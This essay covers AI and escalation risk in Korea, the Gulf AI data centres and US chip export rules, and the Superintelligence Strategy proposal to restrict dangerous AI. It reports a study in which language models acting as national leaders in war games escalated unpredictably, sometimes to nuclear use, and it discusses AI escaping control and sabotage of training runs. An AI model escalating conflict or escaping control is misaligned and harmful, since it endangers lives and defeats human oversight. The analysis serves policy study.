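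*P(real attack, given an alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

Even a very good system, with *d* = 99 percent and *f* = 1 percent, would give mostly false alarms in peacetime. If one movement in 10,000 is real, only about 1 alarm in 100 is. If a crisis raises the share of real movements to one in 100, half of the alarms are real. The system's output is the same in both cases, so a commander who takes "99 percent accurate" to mean that an alarm is 99 percent likely to be real would greatly overestimate that likelihood in a crisis, and overestimate it even more in peacetime.

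Better AI would help. If *f* fell to 0.1 percent, the system would raise a tenth as many false alarms, and about 91 percent of the alarms in the crisis would be real. But nobody can measure these rates for a North Korean nuclear attack, because there has never been one. The system would have been trained on exercises, and its designers would have had to guess how a real attack differs.

A language model that summarises the evidence could add its own errors. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models as the leaders of eight invented countries. All five escalated unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and a game is a poor guide to what an officer would do with a model's advice, but it would be rash to assume that newer models never escalate.

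Meanwhile there is very little time. Ignoring air resistance, a ballistic missile on the most efficient path to a target at distance *R* takes about:

*t = √(2R/g)*

Pyongyang is about 200 kilometres from Seoul, and a simple calculation from distance and gravity gives a missile flight time of about 202 seconds, or less than three and a half minutes. An intercontinental missile would take about half an hour to reach the United States. If South Korean radar operators need one minute to confirm a launch, the president has less than two and a half minutes to react. AI that confirms it in ten seconds would give the president 50 more seconds. Faster analysis can give leaders more time to think, if they don't use the time saved to fire sooner.

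Kill Chain has a longer schedule, because it starts before the launch. When South Korea announced it, officials allowed one minute to detect a threat, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to strike. AI could cut the first five minutes to one, but the whole process would still take 26. Faster missiles could save much more time by shortening the strike itself. North Korea has been reducing the time South Korea has to act with solid-fuel missiles, which don't need fuelling before launch and give satellites less to detect.

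Kim has to consider the same events from Pyongyang. Let *q* be the probability he gives to an imminent allied attack, *W* his loss if he waits and it comes, and *S* his loss if he strikes first. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. He then does better by striking first when:

*q × W > S*

Washington has said that any North Korean nuclear attack would end the regime, so *S* is very large, say 90 out of 100. If enough of Kim's launchers would survive an attack for him to negotiate an end to the war, *W* might be 70, and even certainty of an attack would not justify striking first. But if the allies could find and destroy almost all of them, *W* might be 100, and he would strike first once he thought an attack more than 90 percent likely. If he also believed that his long-range missiles would keep the United States out of the war, as Han thinks North Korea intends, *S* might fall to 60,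 which would lower the threshold to 60 percent.

AI could make nuclear war in Korea more likely even if it worked perfectly. People usually discuss the danger that a false assessment in Pyongyang would make Kim expect an attack. But accurate South Korean tracking of the North's missiles also adds to the risk, because it makes waiting more dangerous for him. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy, and North Korea's mobile missiles were one of their cases. South Korea may therefore be the smaller state whose AI adds most to this risk, even though it is a democracy and its purpose is defensive. The same tracking might also save hundreds of thousands of lives if the North were about to attack.

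The 2022 law is an attempt to solve Kim's problem by making decapitation pointless. If it deters the allies, *q* falls. But it works only if somebody can launch without Kim, so it gives more people the ability to start a nuclear war by mistake. Kim has reason to fear decapitation, since South Korea and the United States have rehearsed strikes on the North's leadership, and Israel killed several of Iran's top commanders in the opening hours of its attack in June 2025.

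### How allies would enter, and what could stop them

After a first strike by either side, American forces would be in the war almost at once, since many of North Korea's likely targets are bases they use. China and Russia would have to decide whether North Korea was the victim. If South Korea had destroyed launchers that were only being hidden, China could reasonably say that its defense treaty with North Korea applied, but it could refuse if the launchers had been about to fire. The evidence either way might be satellite images and an AI system's assessment, which South Korea would be reluctant to share.

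A wider war would take several more decisions. China could send troops to secure the border or the North's nuclear sites without meaning to fight Americans, and the Chinese and American armies might then meet with no agreed line between them. They met that way in Korea in 1950, although neither China nor North Korea had nuclear weapons then.

Better information could interrupt this at several points. A second satellite pass might show that the launchers had no warheads, or that their crews were setting up camp. The allies could announce exercises in more detail, so that the North had less to guess about. They could also keep human analysts who work without seeing the machine's output. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov distrusted a computer report of five American missiles, partly because five seemed too few for a real attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered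 the false alarm.

North Korea may need better warning more than the South does. In September 2017 American bombers flew close to its east coast, and South Korea's intelligence service thought the North had not noticed them on radar. A government that could miss approaching bombers can't be sure that it isn't under attack. AI that helped Kim rule out an attack would lower the risk, but software can do little without data from good radars and satellites.

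Working phone lines between the two Koreas might do more to prevent escalation. North Korea stopped answering the South's regular calls in April 2023. In August 2015, after mines maimed two South Korean soldiers, the two sides exchanged artillery fire and then settled the crisis in talks that lasted over 40 hours. The mine blast of September 2026, which wounded three soldiers, has so far led to denials, loudspeaker broadcasts and missile tests. Cole reports that North Korea's new constitution calls the South a separate country without specifying where the border runs, which leaves more room for a clash over who crossed it.

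The record of past crises on the peninsula is still a serious argument against alarm. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and North Korea later shelled an inhabited South Korean island. Neither attack led to war. Leaders on both sides knew how destructive a war would be, and there is no reason to think AI would make them forget it. The record is less reassuring about a crisis in which leaders have three minutes to decide, because neither attack required a decision that fast.

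### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between great powers that a third party sets off. They worried, for example, that a small nuclear state might fire a missile at one superpower and let it blame the other. In the strict sense, the third party must intend to set off the larger war. If the two Koreas start a war by accident and their allies join it, the war isn't catalytic in that sense, though the result may be just as bad.

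James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, revived the idea that a third party could provoke a war between nuclear powers in *Catalytic nuclear war in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021). Strategists had mostly dismissed it because few actors could deceive a superpower. Johnson argues that AI and the digital systems around nuclear weapons have made deception easier. Without nuclear weapons of its own, a small state or even a private group could corrupt the data used to train a warning system, feed the system false signals, or release a faked video of a leader ordering an attack. The target would have less time to check the information because its own AI had sped up everything else, and it might not understand how its system had reached a conclusion.

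A nuclear war on the peninsula could start with a false report that American special forces had landed near Pyongyang, released while somebody jammed the North's military network. Officers who had lost contact with Kim would see the conditions under which the North's 2022 law calls for a nuclear strike. The culprit would only have to fool a poorly informed government for a few minutes, and defense treaties would then draw in the two Koreas' allies.

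A leader might want to provoke a clash without wanting a world war. In November 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged former president Yoon Suk Yeol over drones that flew to Pyongyang in October 2024. They alleged that he hoped to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law. Yoon denied it. The drones needed no advanced AI, and the North only protested, but the case suggests that people can provoke a crisis for reasons that models of nuclear deterrence leave out.

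The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" in a milder sense, for a nuclear posture meant to draw a powerful patron into a crisis to calm it. South Africa planned to reveal its secret bombs in an emergency so that the United States would intervene. North Korea could try this with China, and could use AI to make a crisis look worse than it was. The strategy works only if the patron mediates instead of joining the fight.

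A deliberate catalytic war seems unlikely. The United States and China would check a faked video against satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, and both could survive a first strike by a state as small as North Korea, so neither has to respond within minutes. The plotter would also have to want a great-power war and expect to survive it, which rules out any rational government in the region. A terrorist group might want such a war but would find it harder than a government would to break into a military network.

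Even if Johnson is right, a smaller state's own AI programme may add little to the risk, because public models can already make the fake video and help with the break-in. The risk depends more on how reckless the plotter is and how easily the warning system is fooled than on who trained the model.

### How many people a Korean war could kill

In 2017 the US Congressional Research Service cited estimates of 30,000 to 300,000 deaths in the first days of a war in Korea, even if the North used only conventional weapons. A study for 38 North that year modelled 25 North Korean warheads fired at Seoul and Tokyo and estimated up to 2.1 million deaths, assuming the yields the North was then thought to have.

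Soot from burning cities could extend the damage by blocking sunlight for years, if enough of it rose above the rain clouds. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection* (Xia et al., 2022) estimated how many people would have no food two years after nuclear wars of different sizes, assuming that countries stopped trading food.

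| Scenario | Direct deaths | People without food two years later | Total as a share of humanity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional war in Korea, first days | 30,000 to 300,000 | Not estimated | Under 0.004% |
| 25 warheads on Seoul and Tokyo | Up to 2.1 million | Not estimated | 0.03% |
| 100 small warheads on Indian and Pakistani cities | 27 million | 255 million | About 3% |
| 4,400 larger warheads, mostly American and Russian | 360 million | 5.3 billion | About 70% |

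The attack on Seoul and Tokyo would pass Maas and colleagues' threshold for deaths, but perhaps not the one for geographical spread. The third scenario is a rough upper limit for North Korea's own arsenal, because North Korea would have to hit crowded cities with almost every warhead it may have. Even that would stay below the 10 percent threshold. Only a war in which the great powers also used their arsenals would clearly pass it.

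The climate figures are disputed. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, modelled a similar war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, with little effect on the climate. The answer depends mainly on how intensely modern cities burn, and Seoul contains a lot of concrete, which does not burn. If Reisner and colleagues are right, a nuclear war confined to Korea would be a regional disaster with a worldwide recession. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a full war there would cost the world about $4 trillion in its first year, which is also below the $10 trillion in Bostrom and Ćirković's definition of a global catastrophe.

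Maas and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing types of weapons. They doubt that autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because building enough of them would cost too much. They consider AI combined with nuclear weapons far more dangerous. By that reasoning, the main catastrophic risk from Kim's drones is that they could start a border clash that escalates to nuclear war, rather than the deaths they could cause directly.

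### Who has promised to keep humans in control

South Korea has done more than most states to write rules for military AI. It and the Netherlands co-hosted the first summit on the subject, in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States and China endorsed a short call to action. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 states endorsed the resulting Blueprint for Action, which calls for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. None of the three texts is binding, and North Korea took no part in the summits.

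The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored a resolution that the UN General Assembly passed in December 2024. It affirms that international law applies to military AI and asks states for their views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A year later the Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, over the opposition of the United States and Russia. Such resolutions are not binding, even on the states that vote for them.

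In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account, quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), is that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

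As Bessent describes it, the 2026 agreement covers many more decisions than the 2024 one but sets a weaker requirement, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's target counts as "involved". The agreement binds neither Korea, though South Korea would probably follow any American rule for joint operations, because an American general would command the combined forces in a war. North Korea has made no comparable promise, and its 2022 law already allows a strike that its leader does not order at the time.

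Most of these promises also cover the wrong step, the decision to fire. In the crisis above, a human makes every such decision, and the damage comes earlier, from an assessment that the human has no time to check. The United States, Britain and France made a better promise in 2022, to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. That promise doesn't cover Kill Chain, which is conventional, but Seoul could apply the same rule to it by requiring analysts to confirm an AI warning from a separate source before it reaches the president. Seoul could do this without Pyongyang's consent, but it would lose some of the minutes it is buying AI to save.

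## Gulf data centres and American control of AI chips

North Korea would struggle to gather the 36,000 modern chips it needs for a frontier training run. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), with less than half North Korea's population, has just finished two buildings with room for almost three times as many chips. It did this through a hosting arrangement in which it provides land, power and money, American companies provide chips and models, and the US government sets the terms. Saudi Arabia is trying to do the same but has built less.

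### What the two states have so far

In May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42, the UAE's main AI company, as leader of a consortium with American partners. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a computing cluster for OpenAI.

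The campus now has buildings for 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the planned capacity, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering its commissioning phase in December 2026, so it was probably not serving users yet. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the buildings could hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, ten times as many as South Korea plans to buy for its frontier project. That many chips could repeat Grok 4's estimated training run in about nine weeks.

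Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the full gigawatt will be ready in early 2028, with computing power equal to about two million Nvidia H100s and a capital cost of $37.9 billion. The site could then repeat Grok 4's training run in about a week. That would be frontier scale, though smaller than OpenAI's largest American sites. Epoch AI expects one Stargate site in Texas to have twice the UAE site's computing power by the end of 2028.

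The gap between what has been announced and what has been built is wider in Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 its state-backed AI company, Humain, said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The same day, the US Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 each for Humain and G42 (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026). In October 2026 Humain announced a smaller plan with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts, with deployment to start in late 2026 (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). Those 84 megawatts are 1.4 percent of the more than 6 gigawatts that Humain wants to build (الاقتصادية, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026). Humain already uses some chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026).

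Access to electricity may limit Humain as much as access to chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes two loans that Humain signed in November. One provides up to $293 million for chips that would draw about 25 megawatts, and the other up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1,000 megawatts.

### Who owns the chips and who may use them

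G42 is building Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to *OpenAI*, from the industry directory Baxtel. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips. If so, an Emirati company would own one of the world's largest AI clusters, but an American company would decide what runs on it.

It is unclear how much computing power Emirati companies may use themselves. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and the rest for American companies. Epoch AI also gives the figure of 100,000, but for "G42 and/or Oracle". G42 may also be buying many of its chips for OpenAI. Much of the new capacity in Saudi Arabia is for foreign customers too. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts will go to an unnamed American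 customer.

### From national caps to a list of trusted buyers

Since October 2023, the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, because it worried that the chips would end up in China.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including South Korea, could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia, North Korea and about 20 others could buy practically none. Every other country, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, would have a cap equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Companies that met security standards could go beyond the cap, and American cloud companies could put up to 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. The rule also restricted exports of the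 weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold about four and a half times the cap. But on May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule would have applied, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. That also ended the control on model weights. The older licensing system remained, and the US government went back to negotiating with each country separately.

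In July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the UAE much better export terms. Until then, export rules had treated the country, a close security partner, "like a serious diversion risk" on paper, according to Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026). The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), makes access depend on who receives the chips.

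| Recipient in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips |
| --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence needed until April 6, 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft | No licence needed |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review |
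| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed, unless BIS adds them to the list |

G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption in April unless they become American companies or BIS approves them again. The first option would put the UAE's leading AI company much more firmly under American law.

The published rule sets no limit on the number of chips and no security standard for the buildings. The May 2025 agreement may contain both, but its full text does not seem to be public. Saudi Arabia received no similar exemption. When the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for Humain, it said the company would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish them in detail.

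### How a licence works and how chips slip through

To get a licence, the exporter tells BIS which chips it wants to ship, how many, who will receive them and who will use them. Officials from several departments review the application and can refuse it or attach conditions, such as guards at the site, checks on customers and regular reports. American law still applies to the chips after delivery, so a buyer who wants to resell them or move them abroad may need another licence. The law also covers chips made in Taiwan, because their makers use American technology.

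The companies on the UAE list skip this process. Officials examine the buyer once instead of approving each sale. BIS expects about 50 fewer applications a year. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days whether to add a company, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally helps review licences, has no stated role.

Diversion means sending legally exported chips to a user whom the rules forbid. Inspectors can catch it by visiting a site and comparing serial numbers with the sales records. They don't have to check every chip. If 500 out of 100,000 were missing, a random check of 500 would find at least one gap with a probability of:

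*1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%*

Inspections work only if the inspector has access to the chips and the labels are accurate. In December 2025, American prosecutors said a smuggling ring had replaced the labels on Nvidia chips with those of an invented company. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but one officer can't do many inspections. BIS also relies on sellers to notice suspicious orders. According to the law firm Reed Smith, official guidance says sellers should be wary if a data centre above a 10-megawatt threshold can't show that it has enough power and cooling.

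The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. One method is to time how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so the round trip over a distance *d* takes at least:

*t = 2d/c*

A chip in Shanghai would need at least 43 milliseconds to respond to a server in Abu Dhabi, about 6,500 kilometres away. A chip that responded in 10 milliseconds could not be in China. Hancock reports that turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang stepped down in November 2026, has helped lawmakers who want to pass this and similar bills.

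Physical smuggling from Stargate UAE seems unlikely. Its chips come in liquid-cooled racks that weigh well over a tonne, and American staff would notice if they disappeared. Smuggling chips through a smaller buyer would be easier.

Remote access is harder to detect because the chips never leave the data centre. A Chinese company could rent them through a front company and train its model from Shanghai, and the location check would still show the chips in the right place. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, training a model for a Chinese customer can trigger a licence requirement if the supplier knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This gives a careless supplier a reason not to ask what the model is for. The UAE rule appears stricter because every end user of the chips must be on the list, but it doesn't specify whether someone who only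 rents time on them counts as an end user.

Washington has also left gaps in its controls. When it dropped the Diffusion Rule, companies became unsure whether Chinese-owned firms outside China still needed licences. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that they did, but only a year later, on May 31, 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips these firms bought in the meantime, and that the guidance let data centres keep using those chips. These gaps probably mattered more in countries like Malaysia than in the Gulf, where every buyer needed a licence anyway.

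### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf in the first days of the war that began on February 28, 2026. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, said that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power. Drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again later in March. The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites Reuters as reporting that the UAE strike was the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre.

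AWS moved customers' work to other regions, but its services from the damaged UAE sites were still disrupted in September, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). There seem to be no reports of damage to the Stargate site, but in April the Iranian armed forces published a video that named it as a target. A map in the video showed the site beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. Abu Dhabi is about 240 kilometres from the Iranian coast. By the formula used earlier for Seoul, a ballistic missile fired from there would arrive in less than four minutes.

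Reuters reported in September that the UAE was planning to replace the single campus with smaller sites around the country. Planners were discussing underground halls, air defences and duplicate equipment, with the most sensitive military work inside mountains. Stan notes that Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. Construction at the original campus has continued, and G42 is preparing for its next phase.

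Spreading out the sites would protect the computing power but could make it harder to oversee, because inspectors would have more places to visit. Epoch AI estimates what Stargate UAE contains partly from satellite images, which can show cooling equipment in a desert but not chips inside a mountain. Using the same sites for military work would also give an enemy a better reason to attack them.

A strike on a data centre could start or widen a war, though the strike itself would not be a global catastrophe. If OpenAI came to depend on Abu Dhabi for an important part of its computing power, a rival could set back American AI without attacking American territory. A government that feared losing the AI race might be tempted to do this, and might misjudge how the United States would respond. Iran's attack is weak evidence on this point, because the two countries were already at war.

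### Theft and use by the host government

To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to put the model's weights there, which adds a place from which someone could steal them. The building's owner could do this more easily than an ordinary hacker because it controls the doors, the power supply and many of the staff. Modern chips can encrypt a model while it runs, but this protection is limited against someone with physical access to the machines. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to defeat similar protections on current servers.

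The UAE has strong reasons not to steal a model or seize the site. It depends on the United States for its defence, and it would lose its supply of new chips if it did either. Those reasons would not apply to a foreign spy on the staff.

The host government can also use AI chips that it buys legally. The July rule lets the Emirati armed forces buy them without a licence, and the published text adds no limits on their use beyond the general American bans on uses such as weapons of mass destruction. UN investigators have said there are credible allegations that the UAE sent weapons to the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan's civil war, which the UAE denies. Using AI for surveillance or a regional war could do great harm, but would not by itself meet the definition of a global catastrophe.

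The number of chips matters more for cyberattacks. North Korea might manage to run a few copies of a stolen model, whereas 100,000 chips, at 16 per copy, could run about 6,000 copies, each working on many tasks at once. The UAE has shown no sign of wanting to launch cyberattacks this way.

### Whether American supply keeps the Gulf away from China

Supporters of the exports argue that the Gulf states will build data centres anyway, so it is better that they use American chips under American conditions. They can point to Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024. Before the investment, G42 agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and said it had sold its Chinese investments, although some reportedly passed to another Abu Dhabi fund. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) says the UAE has promised to prevent diversion and to match its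 investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

The US government wants its partners to choose sides more generally. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the AI supply chain, which the UAE joined in January 2026. Just after China launched its own AI cooperation organisation, a draft State Department letter warned that Pax Silica members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations.

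The threat that the Gulf would otherwise turn to China was fairly weak in 2025. In June, an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also warned that using Huawei's advanced chips anywhere may break American law. The threat will get stronger if China's production grows, so it may have been a better reason to negotiate slowly than to approve large exports early.

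Critics object that the policy puts strategic assets within range of Iranian missiles and under the control of a government that trades heavily with China. They also doubt that Washington will enforce its own conditions. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* cites Emirati support in the Iran war as one reason for the new status, which suggests that the terms depend on more than how well the chips are guarded. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the security risks of the July rule. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX, which the rule favours, had used a cryptocurrency from a company linked to Trump's family to invest $2 billion in Binance. This makes it harder to trust that officials would punish a violation, though it doesn't prove that the investment influenced the rule.

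Both sides tend to overlook how the deal affects the speed of AI development. If chips are the main shortage, a chip used in Abu Dhabi can't be used in Texas, and the deal mostly changes where the work happens. If electricity is the main shortage, Gulf power lets American companies expand faster than they could at home, which adds to total computing power and may leave less time for safety work. Humain's loans suggest that grid connections are scarce in Saudi Arabia too, but the UAE has built 200 megawatts in about a year and a half. Hosting therefore probably speeds up the leading companies somewhat, which may add more to global risk than anything the Gulf states do with their own share of the chips.

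### What the host could do if Washington cut it off

The US government can cut off access to an American model almost at once. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. The government could also order American staff home, stop software support and block new chips.

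Disabling chips that are already in Abu Dhabi would be much harder. They can run without Nvidia's permission, and the UAE could run a published Chinese model on them. Each copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs two or three servers, so 100,000 chips could run at least 4,000 copies. The UAE would lose the best American models but keep a service only a few months behind them, and it would have far more computing power than any other smaller state has used for a national model.

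Training a new model would be harder. The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, one of the largest open models of 2023, on about 4,000 chips, but it rented them from Amazon. In 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, which it built from one of Alibaba's models. Emirati engineers therefore have more experience than North Korea's, but they are not publicly known to have managed a training run on 100,000 chips without American help.

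The hardware would also wear out. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, faulty chips or their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 percent of chips would fail each year if nobody could repair or replace them, leaving 83 percent working after two years. Over the same two years, the computing power used to train frontier models would grow 25-fold at the current pace. A cluster that could match a frontier training run on the day of the cutoff would then have about a thirtieth of the necessary power.

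## A proposal to stop the spread of dangerous AI

Washington now decides, buyer by buyer, who may own advanced American chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes going much further. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper proposes treating AI chips like enriched uranium and persuading rival powers, including China, to keep the most dangerous AI away from "rogue actors". The term mostly refers to terrorists, but the paper also mentions rogue regimes, so it could include North Korea.

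### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where every advanced AI chip is. Sellers would need licences much like those the US requires today, though some sales to buyers with a good record would be exempt if the buyers reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would record what happened between visits, and officials would check that chips declared broken had been scrapped.

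Built-in software could let a chip confirm its location and shut down if smugglers had moved it. The software could also require regular electronic permission for the chip to keep running, or let it connect only to chips on an approved list, which would make it hard to join thousands of smuggled chips for a training run. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some smugglers to get around these measures.

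Hendrycks and colleagues also propose protecting model weights and research ideas. Companies would vet their staff and limit who can reach the weights, and governments would share what they know about hackers' methods. The aim is to stop well-funded terrorists and employees with ideological motives. Hendrycks and colleagues think security against the most capable states is implausible, partly because American AI companies need their many researchers who are Chinese citizens. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) likewise says that keeping weights from foreign adversaries would take "a level of security never seen before". North Korea is much poorer than the leading powers, but its hackers have stolen billions of dollars from cryptocurrency exchanges, so security designed to stop terrorists may not stop them.

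Governments would also agree to ban releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. The ban may come too late, since the best open models may already be as good at virology as OpenAI's o3, which outscored experts in 2025.

Finally, developers would build safeguards into their models and services. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter users' questions and the model's answers, and add "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal activity resembles weapons work. They can also check who their customers are. These safeguards work best while the developer hosts the model.

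### Why rivals might cooperate

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival governments don't need to trust each other to keep such weapons from terrorists, because each benefits from doing so. This is why the United States wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an American programme called Nunn–Lugar helped secure its weapons and uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States could encourage China to guard its AI chips in the same way.

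This argument is much stronger for terrorists than for smaller states. Almost any government could be the victim of a terrorist with a pathogen, but a hostile small state often has a powerful ally. Russia voted for UN sanctions on North Korea for years, then shut down the panel that monitored them. China has also let its companies publish the weights of their best models, which suggests that it has so far seen more benefit than danger in the spread of AI.

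### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the superpowers to restrain each other through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each government would hold back from building AI that could dominate other states or escape its control, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project if it came close. The rivals might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb it as a last resort.

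A smaller state's project would usually be the easiest to sabotage, because it would have few sites and the state could do little to retaliate. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and neither attack led to war. North Korea is an exception. The United States considered bombing its main nuclear site in 1994, but North Korea could have shelled Seoul in response. The same threat would help protect a North Korean data centre from bombs, though much less from hackers. A state that hosts a superpower's data centres, as the UAE does, could be attacked because of a project it does not control.

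Smaller states could also sabotage AI projects themselves. North Korean hackers might corrupt an American training run and leave clues pointing to China. Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM works only if dangerous AI stays in the hands of rational actors. But sabotaging a project takes far less AI than building one, so denying North Korea chips would not remove this danger.

### What the nuclear treaty achieved

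In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to prevent this. It let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promised never to build any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a simple ban. Other countries objected, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty only after the superpowers added the promise of civilian technology.

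About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme. The effect of the civilian help is less clear. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving it are more likely to seek weapons, but also that those that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, admits that the system has failed to stop several countries, but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have", according to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*.

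North Korea was one of the failures. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other governments had known about the problem for fourteen years but found no way to stop it that they were willing to use.

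### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | AI is harder or easier to control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium | Anyone with the weights can copy them in hours | Harder |
| Civilian use | Specialists work at a limited number of sites | More than a billion people use it | Harder |
| Developers | Mostly governments | Mostly private companies | Easier for now |
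| Threshold | The material needed for a bomb changes little | The compute needed for a given ability falls every year | Harder over time |
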